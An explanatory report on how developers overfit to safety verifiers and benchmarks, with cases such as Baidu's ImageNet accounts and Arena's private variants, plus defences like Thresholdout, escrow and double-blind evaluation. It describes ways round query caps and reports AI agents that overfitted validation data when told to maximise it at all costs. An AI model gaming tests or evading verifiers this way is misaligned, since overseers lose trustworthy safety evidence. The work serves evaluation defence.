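When the scores agree, the developer learns nothing else about the holdout, so the query does not count toward the limit. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit stays below roughly the square of that size.

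To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 attributes and random labels, so no classifier could truly be more than 50 percent accurate. They built a classifier from 500 attributes that looked useful on both the training set and an ordinary holdout of 10,000 cases. The classifier appeared to be 63 percent accurate on both. Thresholdout prevented this false result.

The proven guarantee requires far more data. The theorem's formula requires about 16 million holdout cases to keep every answer within 0.1 of the truth with 95 percent confidence, for 400 queries of which up to ten overfit. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and they used looser ones in the experiment. An operator with 10,000 scenes would be relying on experiments like theirs, because the theorem would not apply.

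### Limits on any method

The Ladder avoids the harder problem of returning an accurate score for every adaptive query. An operator who reports unmodified test scores for k adaptive queries on n scenes risks an error on the order of √(k/n). Adding noise to the scores can reduce this to about k^(1/4)/√n, or 0.045 for 400 queries on 10,000 scenes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Hardt and Jonathan Ullman also proved a computational limit, as did Ullman and Thomas Steinke. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries. Inefficient algorithms can answer exponentially many but would take too long to run. For 10,000 scenes, the limit is about 100 million queries. A team tuning by hand would never reach it, although a large automated search might.

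Reporting several measures separately makes the problem harder, even when the service tracks only the best results. The warehouse service might return collision risk, speed and energy use, and buyers might weight them differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points out that many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting, so the service publishes more. The test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of queries, k, if the number of measures is fixed, but with √k if the number of measures also grows with log k.

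Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks, using 2,048 submissions on one and 32,768 on each of the others. They compared two kinds of feedback: new records in the overall score, and task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The attacker's final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-back ones in 49 percent of trials with overall scores and 95 percent with task-by-task results. They leave open how often ordinary development would cause the same problem.

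### How much each answer reveals

An operator can compare designs by counting the possible sequences of answers. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a bound that goes back to Dwork and colleagues. If the answers can come out in M different ways, they can lead the developer to at most M final candidates. With probability 1 − δ, the scores of all M are within √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)) of the truth. For 400 queries on 10,000 scenes and 95 percent confidence, the bound gives these figures:

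| What the service returns | Possible sequences of answers | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, ending at the first pass | 400 | 0.02 |
| Improved or not, ending at the seventh improvement | About 5 trillion | 0.04 |
| Pass or fail for all 400 queries | 2^400 | 0.12 |
| Score to two decimal places | 101^400 | 0.30 |
| Score to six decimal places | About 10^2400 | 0.53 |
| Recordings of failures | Practically unlimited | None of any use |

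Actual errors may be much smaller than these limits. The majority attack inflates the score by only about 0.045, even with exact scores. The attack works almost as well with rounded scores, because rounding gives little protection until it is coarser than about 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 scenes.

The design in the first row comes from *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018). Suppose any unsafe controller passes by luck with probability at most p, and the developer may make up to s attempts but must stop at the first pass. The chance that an unsafe controller passes is then at most s × p, the same bound as if the developer had fixed all s controllers in advance. With 400 attempts and a p of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 4 percent. If the developer may continue until a second pass, the bound becomes s² × p, which is 16 in this example and therefore useless, because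 a probability can't exceed 1.

Nakkiran and Błasiok offer this design as an alternative to preregistration because it lets researchers change their hypothesis after each failure. The design suits the warehouse team, which cannot list its candidates in advance but could work with a pass or fail for each.

Sparse answers from a verifier need not slow development much. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets and told some agents only whether each model had improved on the best so far. These agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores. But all the agents also had training data to learn from, so sparse answers would probably slow a team more if its only feedback came from the verifier.

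### What a cap does about the wet floor

These guarantees assume that the test cases are a random sample of the situations the robot will meet in use. They limit sampling error, and a larger test set makes them stronger. They do not cover the overstated grip at the loading dock, because that error is systematic.

In Nakkiran and Błasiok's bound, p is the chance that an unsafe controller passes. A controller that brakes late at the dock passes every time because the floor is dry in every simulated scene. Its p is therefore 1, and the bound offers no protection even against a single attempt. Thresholdout has the same weakness if the training and holdout scenes come from the same world model. The late-braking controller then scores equally well on both, so Thresholdout returns the high training score and deducts nothing from the budget.

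A verifier that simulates its test cases can also defend against sampling error more easily by drawing new scenes for every query, which defeats the majority attack. The Ladder and Thresholdout are more useful when the scenes are recordings from real warehouses, because those recordings are expensive to replace. For the simulated warehouse, the theory mostly addresses sampling error, which the operator can already remove.

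A cap can still slow the discovery of systematic errors. If, as in the earlier example, one candidate in 100 exploits a gap in the world model, allowing 20 random candidates instead of 100 cuts the chance of testing at least one such candidate from 63 to 18 percent. But developers don't search at random. Suppose the controller has 1,000 possible braking points at the dock, and the verifier passes any that would stop the robot in time on a dry floor. The team wants the latest one that passes, because late braking saves time. It can find that point in ten queries by testing the middle of the remaining range each time, even if the service returns only a pass or fail. A cap of 20 would not prevent this, and none of the theorems gives a cap that would.

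Bertran and colleagues also test for overfitting by giving a short description of the winning method to a new agent that has no access to the validation data, then checking whether it gets an equally good result. In their experiments, this exposed agents that had tuned to quirks of the data, because their gains disappeared. The test would not expose the late-braking controller, because a new team told only to "brake late at the dock" would reproduce both the high score and the danger.

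Some evidence from image recognition suggests that the systematic part can be larger. Fregonara and colleagues cite studies in which scores fell on newly collected test images, mainly because the new images differed from the old ones rather than because researchers had reused the old test sets.

### The cost of withholding counterexamples

A counterexample is a case in which the controller fails, such as a recording of a simulated collision. It helps the developer most in repairing a fault, but it also reveals the most about the verifier. Chaibub Neto and colleagues object that even capping submissions and rounding scores makes it harder for contestants to improve their models, and withholding counterexamples would make it harder still.

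Suppose a controller fails in exactly one of 1,000 warehouse layouts. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the team knows which layout after one query. If it returns only pass or fail, the team can repeatedly submit versions that stand still in half of the layouts that could still contain the fault. Finding the layout this way takes ten queries, half of a 20-query budget. Withholding the counterexample therefore mainly increases the number of queries the team needs, because it can still find the layout.

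Secrecy can also hide mistakes in the world model. An engineer watching a recording might notice that the simulated robot drives through a shelf, or that the dock is dry while it is raining outside. If only the operator sees the recordings, fewer people can notice such mistakes.

An operator could compromise by counting each counterexample as several queries, or by naming only the type of failure, such as a collision at a corner. If the operator releases a full scene, it should stop using that scene for scoring, because the team could write a special rule for it. Testing on new scenes of the same type would show whether the repair works more generally.

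It is usually better to use separate verifiers for development and acceptance. The development verifier can give the team as many counterexamples as it likes, while the acceptance verifier returns only a pass or fail. The team can then repair faults without learning much about the acceptance test. But this helps against systematic error only if the acceptance verifier does not make the same mistakes as the development verifier.

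### Getting round a cap

A team can most easily evade a query cap by opening more accounts. Ten accounts with 40 queries each give the team 400 queries, which raises √(k/n) from about 0.06 to 0.2. Blum and Hardt note that giving each team its own Ladder works only if nobody uses several accounts. Their alternative is to run one Ladder for each leaderboard position, shared by all contestants. A verifier service can check company registrations and payment details, but a contractor or subsidiary may still look like a separate customer.

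Companies that share their results can have the same effect without breaking any rules. The operator should therefore also count queries per test set, across all customers, and replace the set when the total gets too high. However, one customer could use up a shared budget and leave nothing for the others.

A surrogate verifier is harder to stop. The team can train a model on its past submissions to predict the service's scores, test thousands of controllers on that model, and submit only the most promising. A cap reduces the number of training examples, and coarse answers make each one less useful. But the surrogate only has to be accurate for the kind of controller the team cares about. If late-braking controllers score well, the surrogate will learn to rate them highly too. The team could also build its own world model from floor plans and textbook physics without making any queries.

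A team can also test many candidates in one submission. Suppose it builds a controller that recognises each scene and uses candidate 1 in one scene, candidate 2 in two scenes, candidate 3 in four, and so on. In the remaining scenes, the controller makes decisions already known to be right. If each candidate either succeeds or fails in all its scenes, the team can work out exactly which candidates failed from the total number of failures, because every combination gives a different total. With 10,000 scenes, one exact score can reveal the results for 13 candidates. A score rounded to the nearest percentage point can reveal the results for at most six, and a pass-or-fail result for only one. The operator can also limit the size of submissions and inspect them for code that switches between controllers.

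Other outputs can reveal information. If the verifier stops at the first collision, the running time shows roughly how far the controller got. Error messages can describe the scene in which a run crashed. The operator should either count such details as part of the answer or withhold them.

An auditor can ask the operator for the total number of queries to each test set and everything the service returned. They can then check that the answers had the promised precision and that the service stopped answering at the cap. They can also look for accounts with the same owner, or nearly identical controllers submitted by different customers. None of this would reveal a surrogate on the developer's own computers.

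### When the developer owns the verifier

A cap does little to limit what a developer learns if the developer runs the verifier on its own machines. The developer can copy the program, reset the counter or remove the code that rounds the scores. It can also learn, without making any queries, that the dock is always dry by reading the world model. A self-imposed cap may help an honest developer avoid fooling itself, but an outsider cannot rely on it.

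Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents, acting as developers, direct access to the validation data used for scoring and told them to maximise the validation result at all costs. The agents set a new record 102 times, and in 38 of those cases the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on held-back data.

Hiding the verifier from developers also makes it harder for others to check. Outsiders can audit a world model more easily if it is public, but then any developer can copy it and tune against the copy without limit. The operator could instead show the world model to independent auditors under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors could look for mistakes such as the dry floor before the first developer submits a controller.

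## What happened when benchmarks limited submissions?

Benchmark operators have limited submissions for more than a decade. In the best-known breach, a team got around the limit by opening more accounts. These limits work much like a query cap on a verifier service.

### Baidu's extra accounts

ImageNet ran a yearly contest for programs that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers could submit entries to its test server at most twice a week. On 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had evaded the limit by using multiple accounts. Two weeks later, ImageNet identified the group as a team from Baidu, a Chinese technology company. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, when the rule allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of these submissions in five days in March.

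The organisers wrote that someone had alerted them to the breach and that they discovered it on 14 May. They could reconstruct it because their server had recorded the date and account of every submission, but they did not explain how they linked the 30 accounts to one team.

They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked Baidu to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper. The company then dismissed the scientist responsible, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

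The organisers worried that the team could pick the best of many nearly identical entries, but the gain from that alone was probably small. According to the newspaper, the test set had 100,000 images. If a program gets 5 percent of them wrong, sampling error shifts its measured error rate by about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 unrelated and equally good entries would then look about 0.19 points better than it is, while the best of the 48 that the rule allowed would look about 0.15 points better.

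They also worried that the team could use the test results to decide which methods to develop next. The gain from doing so is harder to estimate because it depends on what the team learned from each score and how it used that information.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena then gives each model a score, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes.

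Arena had no cap on submissions. Companies could test unreleased models under anonymous labels, and Arena published scores only for models that the companies later released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted the private entries by collecting a sample of votes between January and March 2025. It found 27 variants from Meta shortly before the company released Llama 4, 10 from Google and one from Reka, a small start-up. It found 16 more from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. It found none from academic laboratories.

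A company with private scores for 27 variants can release the one that did best, and the public sees only that score. The researchers simulated how much this raises the score, but the paper gives two inconsistent figures. The gain is about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage, but about 100 points for only 10 variants in the summary of findings. If the scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65.

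Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new users voted. That estimate is plausible if the gain comes only from luck. With 3,000 votes, sampling error is roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high.

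The researchers also tested the live leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one model without telling Arena that they were the same. They did this through Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete there. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. But with margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high until new votes corrected it.

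Two differently tuned versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a fair defence of private testing, as long as the score is meant to measure what voters like.

In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference and should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, added the version that Meta had published for download, and promised to update its policies. New votes would not have corrected the customised version's score, because the new voters would have had much the same tastes. Willison also criticised Arena's first reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Arena had said that it published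 only the score of the model a company released, but a company can still choose which model to release after seeing the private scores.

Private entries also let a company see what users ask. When the researchers increased their variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. They then trained models on Arena data and reported a relative gain of up to 112 percent on ArenaHard, a related test. Arena noted that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result may not apply to human votes. Extra queries to a safety verifier would likewise help a team train a surrogate for it.

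### How Arena changed its rules

In its reply, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. Under the rule it adopted in September 2025, recorded in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, every publicly released model that a company had first tested anonymously gets a "preliminary" tag. LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, dropped the 10-model threshold but also replaced the figure of 2,000 with "enough fresh votes".

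Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their public release. The company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Nobody can pause or stop the test of a public model once it has begun, even if the model is performing poorly.

Companies can still do that in private. In October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allowed them to test multiple variants, with no stated maximum, and to withdraw a private variant before its score settled. It did not require anyone to publish how many variants a company had tried. The new rules reduce the effect of lucky votes and tie each early score to a particular model, but a reader still can't tell whether a score was the best of two or the best of 40.

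### MS MARCO and NIST

MS MARCO, a family of tests for search software, limits each group to two submissions a month, according to Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) in *MS MARCO*. Only one of the two may be a very small change, such as a new random seed or a slightly different setting. Every submission is public, so anyone can see which groups enter often.

Craswell and colleagues looked for overfitting on the leaderboard for ranking documents. The three busiest institutions had made 12, 11 and 7 submissions, and the top entry came from an institution that had made two. Each entry also had to answer 45 extra queries that did not count towards its public score. On these queries, the top entry's expected rank was third or fourth with the leaderboard's own relevance labels, and fifth or sixth with more detailed ones. They think an entry that had reached the top by overfitting would have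 dropped further among about 40 competitors.

The evidence is modest, because 45 queries are too few to reveal a small inflation in scores and the researchers were assessing their own leaderboard. They also acknowledge that a limit per group cannot prevent overfitting across groups. Groups share code and copy whatever scores well, so the field can gradually tune its systems to one set of queries.

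NIST's face-recognition tests impose a much longer wait of four calendar months between a developer's submissions. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the wait is meant to slow down tuning to the test data and save NIST's computing resources. NIST kept the interval when it later split the programme in two. A team that obeyed each benchmark's rules could make about 104 submissions a year to ImageNet, 24 to MS MARCO and three to NIST. However, NIST runs its tests continuously, so the interval slows tuning without limiting the total number of attempts.

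NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) did not allow developers to enter anonymously, and NIST published the results under the name of their organisation. This makes Baidu's use of multiple accounts harder to copy, because a second account would need a second organisation willing to sign the agreement.

### Why old test sets lasted

Developers have reused some popular test sets for years without any limit on submissions, and this has done less harm than the worst-case theory allows. In the worst case, 1,000 adaptive queries to a test set of 50,000 images could inflate a score by about 14 percentage points, ignoring constants. To measure the actual effect, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another collection of labelled images, following the original procedures closely, and rescored existing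 models on them.

According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), scores generally fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and tuning to the old test explained little or none of the fall. Yadav and Bottou similarly found no overfitting when they released a new test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

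Competitions on the website Kaggle gave a similar result. Entrants see a public ranking during the contest, and the organisers decide the final ranking on separate data that they use only once. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But Kaggle limits daily submissions, so its contests are weaker evidence about unlimited access than the image tests are.

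Researchers have proposed several explanations. One, from Mania and colleagues, is that models make similar mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with 62 percent if their mistakes had been independent. Trying a second similar model therefore adds little chance of a luckier score. At that level of agreement, the sampling errors of two models have a correlation of about 0.6, which cuts the inflation from picking the best model by more than a third.

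If researchers fix their models in advance, standard statistics guarantee with 95 percent confidence that 50,000 images are enough to score about 257,000 models all within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for how similar the models are raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues also prove a result for adaptive choices, but it requires all the models that a developer might have submitted to be similar, and agreement among 66 finished models does not establish that.

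Having more possible answers may also reduce overfitting to the test set, as Feldman and colleagues have argued. On 10,000 test cases with two possible answers, random guessers score 50 percent, give or take about 0.5 points. With 1,000 possible answers, they score 0.1 percent, give or take about 0.03 points. Lucky guesses therefore give an attacker much smaller gains to combine. A wrong guess also reveals less, because it rules out only one of 1,000 answers.

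Finally, most developers are not trying to extract the test data. Blum and Hardt suggested that developers mainly check whether they have beaten the previous best and ignore the rest, which limits what they learn about the test data. Zrnic and Hardt derived better guarantees for developers who make little use of old results. Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these reasons.

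### Does this reassurance apply to a safety verifier?

The benchmark evidence applies only partly to safety verifiers, because a leaderboard needs to rank models correctly, whereas a safety verifier compares a number with a limit. In the replications, the ranking mostly stayed the same but the scores fell. Suppose every warehouse controller turned out to have twice its measured collision risk on a new set of scenes. The ranking would stay the same, but a controller that the verifier had certified at 1 in 10,000 would have a risk of 1 in 5,000. Accuracy to within one percentage point wouldn't be much use either, since one percentage point is 100 times the permitted risk.

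Having many possible answers no longer protects against inflated scores if the robot only has to stop or carry on, or if the verifier returns only a pass or fail. Similarity among candidates still reduces the inflation from sampling error, but if all 100 controllers brake late on the wet floor at the loading dock, comparing their scores will not reveal the shared fault.

The assumption that developers do not attack the test is also less safe when passing it allows deployment. Baidu's team broke the rules of a research contest, and a contract to supply robots could be worth far more. Automation makes an attack easier, but automated search is not always harmful. Mania and colleagues observed limited overfitting in two large automated searches on CIFAR-10, one over settings and one over network designs, and found that models stayed similar throughout both. The instructions and the feedback seem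 to matter more. Bertran and colleagues' agents often overfitted when told to maximise the validation result at all costs, and Allouah and Duchi's attack succeeded most often when it received detailed feedback.

Most of the reassuring evidence describes typical models and typical competitions. If 199 of 200 controllers had accurate scores and one had exploited the verifier, a study of all 200 would find little overfitting. The regulator would still have approved one dangerous robot controller, which might be in use in hundreds of warehouses.

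### What made the breaches visible

Baidu's team could not alter or delete the evidence because the organisers kept the records. If the team had run the test server itself, its log might have shown 48 submissions. But an independent operator is not enough. Arena knew how many variants each company had tested, but the public learned Meta's count from outsiders who had collected votes themselves. A public list like MS MARCO's would have made that work unnecessary.

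Records also need to reliably identify who made each submission. ImageNet's server counted each account's submissions correctly, but the limit failed because one team had 30 accounts. NIST's signed agreements and MS MARCO's grouping by institution come closer to tracking how much each developer has learned.

The ImageNet organisers noticed the breach more than five months after it began, and by then the team had already put its results in a paper. The organisers could still warn readers that the results were not comparable, but a warehouse operator might have had the robot running for months. A verifier service should therefore look for linked accounts and unusual bursts of queries before it issues a pass.

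## What does a held-out verifier kept by someone else add?

A held-out verifier gives the chosen candidate a second score that the developer could not tune against. If the two verifiers make different mistakes, the errors that got the candidate chosen will not raise its second score. If they share a mistake, both scores will be too high, and the second will make the first look more trustworthy than it is.

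### What the custodian can hold back

The party that keeps the verifier is its custodian. A custodian for the warehouse robot could hold back any of the following.

| Held back | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New test cases from the same world model | Luck in the cases that the team used for selection | The mistake about the wet floor |
| A second specification | A loophole in the definition of harm, such as ignoring shelves that fall on people | Any error in the world model |
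| A second simulator, built from the same description of the warehouse | Programming errors and poor approximations | Errors in the description, such as the wrong grip |
| A world model that another team built from its own measurements | Wrong assumptions about the floor, brakes or workers | Assumptions that both teams make |

A secret specification can be unfair, because the team cannot design for a rule it has never seen. The custodian should therefore publish what counts as harm and keep only the formal version, the scenes or the world model secret.

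A second proof checker adds little if it works from the same world model. If Lean accepts a proof that a controller is safe on a dry floor, any other sound checker will accept it too. In the puzzle games described earlier, a second checker could not have supplied the moves missing from the system's rules. It would protect against bugs in the first checker, which is useful when the proofs come from an automated search that might accidentally find one.

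### How an escrow works

In an escrow, the custodian holds the verifier and runs it only under agreed conditions. A basic procedure has six steps:

1. Another team builds the verifier and deposits it before the developer chooses a final candidate. The custodian publishes the verifier's hash, the pass mark and the rule for crashed runs.
2. The custodian tries the verifier on reference controllers whose behaviour is already known, including a dangerous one.
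3. The developer freezes the candidate, publishes its hash and hands it over, together with its development score and the number of earlier attempts.
4. The custodian announces the run and then runs the verifier once.
5. The custodian publishes the result by a fixed date, whatever it is.
6. The custodian retires the verifier, releases it for inspection and replaces it with a new one.

The early hash stops anyone from swapping the verifier after seeing the candidate. The trial on reference controllers is there because a program that has never run on a real controller may well crash, and repairing it during the official run could change the result. Announcing the run lets others notice if its result is never reported.

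An auditor can check the order of the hashes and announcements, and confirm that the controller in the warehouse has the same hash as the one the custodian tested. If the team adjusts the braking after the test, the result no longer applies to the controller in use. Releasing the verifier after it is retired lets outsiders look for mistakes in its world model that they couldn't see while it was secret.

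### What a failure gives away

Suppose the held-out verifier fails the warehouse controller after the team's own verifier passed it. Even a bare "fail" is informative. The engineers might ask where the two verifiers' world models could disagree, suspect the loading dock, make the robot brake earlier there and resubmit the controller.

The new controller may well be safer. But the team used the held-out verifier to decide what to change, which made it a development verifier, so a pass on the second attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first would have been. Each extra attempt is also another chance to pass by luck. If the team sent all 100 candidates to the held-out verifier and kept the best, selection would inflate the result as much as before.

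Using a new verifier for each attempt is safest, but world models are expensive to build, so a custodian may have to reuse one under a strict query cap and return only a pass or fail. Other developers also learn from published failures, so the custodian should count every published result against the verifier's useful life, whichever company submitted the candidate. The custodian can explain a failure in full once it has retired the verifier. If the failure reveals a danger in robots already at work, the custodian should explain it immediately, even though the verifier can't be reused afterward.

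### Independent and shared errors

In the normal model, the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.55 on average, of which 1.77 is true safety and 1.77 is error. Suppose the held-out verifier's errors are as large as the first verifier's, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of ρ. On average, the held-out verifier then repeats a share ρ of the error that helped the winner:

expected held-out score = 1.77 + ρ × 1.77

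As before, one point corresponds to halving the collision risk. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per shift according to the development verifier, the true risk is about 1 in 2,900.

| Correlation between errors | Expected held-out score | Risk the held-out verifier would report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 0.8 | 3.19 | 1 in 7,800 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1 in 10,000 |

The held-out score is right on average if the held-out verifier's errors are independent of those of the verifier used for tuning, but it misses 80 percent of the inflation if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In that case, an auditor who saw risk estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 7,800 might think they agreed well, although the true risk is more than twice the higher estimate.

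Even with independent errors, a single held-out score is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for a given winning score. An auditor who knew that error and true safety varied equally could estimate true safety better by halving the winning score. That estimate is typically off by about 0.7 points, compared with 1 point for the held-out score. In practice nobody knows how much each varies, and an independent verifier provides evidence about this.

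The benefit is clearest when a candidate exploits a large gap in the world model. In the earlier example, one candidate in 100 gains 10 points from such a gap. That candidate typically scores about 10 on the development verifier and about 0 on a verifier without the gap, a difference too large to plausibly be noise.

Two verifiers can share a mistake even when the average correlation between their errors is low. Their world models might differ on workers, brakes and shelves but both treat the dock as dry. The verifiers' errors would look nearly independent on ordinary controllers, but both would pass a controller that brakes late on a wet dock. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the held-out verifier shares the specific mistake that the selected controller exploits.

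### Measuring and building independence

The two verifiers' scores can agree because the verifiers share errors or because both are accurate, so comparing the scores cannot establish that the errors are independent. In the normal model, errors with a correlation of 0.8 produce scores with a correlation of 0.9. Independent errors would produce the same correlation if the standard deviation of true safety were three times that of the errors.

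To tell these cases apart, someone has to measure the real warehouse. An auditor could measure the robot's braking distance at 20 places, subtract each world model's prediction, and see whether the two models are wrong in the same places and the same direction. Twenty measurements give only a rough answer. If the two models' errors had a measured correlation of 0.5, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The auditor should therefore include the places where the winning controller behaves most unusually, such as the dock.

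A custodian can also build in some independence by hiring a different team and requiring it to take its own measurements and use different physics software. Both teams should list their inputs, including floor plans, the brake maker's data sheet and any language model that wrote part of the code. An auditor can then look for shared sources and ask for a second source where an error would matter most. Hiring different people is not enough by itself; the 66 ImageNet models described earlier were right and wrong on the same images far more often than chance would predict.

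A physical trial of the frozen controller on a wet dock doesn't rely on any simulator's assumptions. But it would take about 30,000 shifts without a collision to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the collision risk is below 1 in 10,000 per shift. A trial can check a suspected fault with much less testing than it needs to confirm an overall risk.

### Verifiers that nobody has built yet

A developer cannot tune against a verifier that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) applies this idea to research that uses language models to label data, where a researcher can reword the prompt until the model gives the desired answer. Under the paper's protocol, the researcher chooses the prompt and settings using current models, registers them along with a list of eligible future models, and runs the final analysis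 on the first eligible model released afterwards.

They tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew the true answer. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so they took the true share of AI-written reviews to be zero. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. Nobody had tried to change the diets, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time. They counted a configuration as manipulating the result if the model labelled at least 3 percent of reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time.

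Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. In the review task, 23 combinations of model and configuration produced a false result, but in 17 of them (73.9 percent) the configuration did not produce one on the next model. The same was true of 32 of 44 combinations (72.7 percent) in the diary task. They registered their experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Seven configurations had manipulated the last model released before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

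Much of the manipulation in the diary task was probably luck. Across the valid results, 44 of 184 combinations (24 percent) crossed the 53 percent line. A configuration that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next 27 percent of the time, hardly more often than other configurations. With only 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would cross the line about 31 percent of the time. A fresh measurement, even on the same model, would remove most of that luck.

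The review task gives better evidence of shared weaknesses. Only 12 percent of combinations produced a false result, but 26 percent of those carried over to another model. Asking for ten reviews to be classified in one prompt produced false results with three successive models from two companies: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The protocol held up moderately well against a more calculating researcher. At least 60 percent of manipulations failed when the researcher registered either the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model or the one that had worked most often before. Better models do not fully explain the protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still each be manipulated by at least one configuration, but the researcher had to choose it without being able to try it on that model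 before its release.

For the warehouse, this suggests that a regulator could require developers to freeze their controllers now and judge them with a world model due next spring. Until the builders finish that model, nobody can leak a copy. But the results for language models may not transfer, for several reasons:

- Eligible language models appeared so often that the median wait was about 10 days, whereas a good warehouse model might take a year to build.
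- A new version of a world model usually starts from the old version's code and data, so the dry dock could survive the update. In the study, the next language model often came from another company. When Thomas and colleagues considered one company at a time, at least half of the manipulations still failed, but the numbers were small.
- The study tried only 11 configurations. An automated search could test thousands of controllers on every existing verifier and keep one that exploits a mistake common to them all, which would be more likely to fool the next verifier too.

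Even if the rates did transfer, about one manipulated result in four would still get through, which is a lot for a safety test.

### Google's double-blind pilot

The warehouse team may not want to share its controller with a custodian, who will not want to share the verifier with the team. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither side had to hand over its secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the test as the first of its kind for a proprietary frontier-class model.

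OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Google supplied. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, provided PySyft, the program that managed the exchange.

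The test ran in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory with a key that software cannot read. The company that owns the machine should therefore be unable to see what is inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave. The hardware hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes.
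2. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. A random number supplied by that party shows that the report is fresh.
3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both over encrypted connections.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve.
5. The enclave releases the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

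In the pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them.

Reviewing the code is difficult because each party may want to keep some of its code secret, and secret code could leak the prompts. In the proposed design, secret code may call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google did not manage this for Gemini because rewriting the model's software to use only open-source components was too large a task. AVERI therefore accepted code it could not fully inspect.

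The pilot also relied on Google's cloud to run the enclave and on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hashes. Trask and colleagues disclose these weaknesses and plan to work on them, but for now the evaluator has to trust the company whose model it is testing. Trask is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined names Google among PySyft's early funders.

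Enclaves can fail. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions several published kinds of attack on them, including side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect signs such as timing. The signed hashes identify the software version, so users can refuse versions with known faults.

The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but not that the test exposes inflated results. The pilot held back test prompts and did not involve a simulator or world model. It also did not address selective reporting. The enclave's host can switch it off, and the parties decide between themselves who receives the result. A warehouse escrow could use the same technology, but would still need a public announcement before the run and a duty to publish afterwards.

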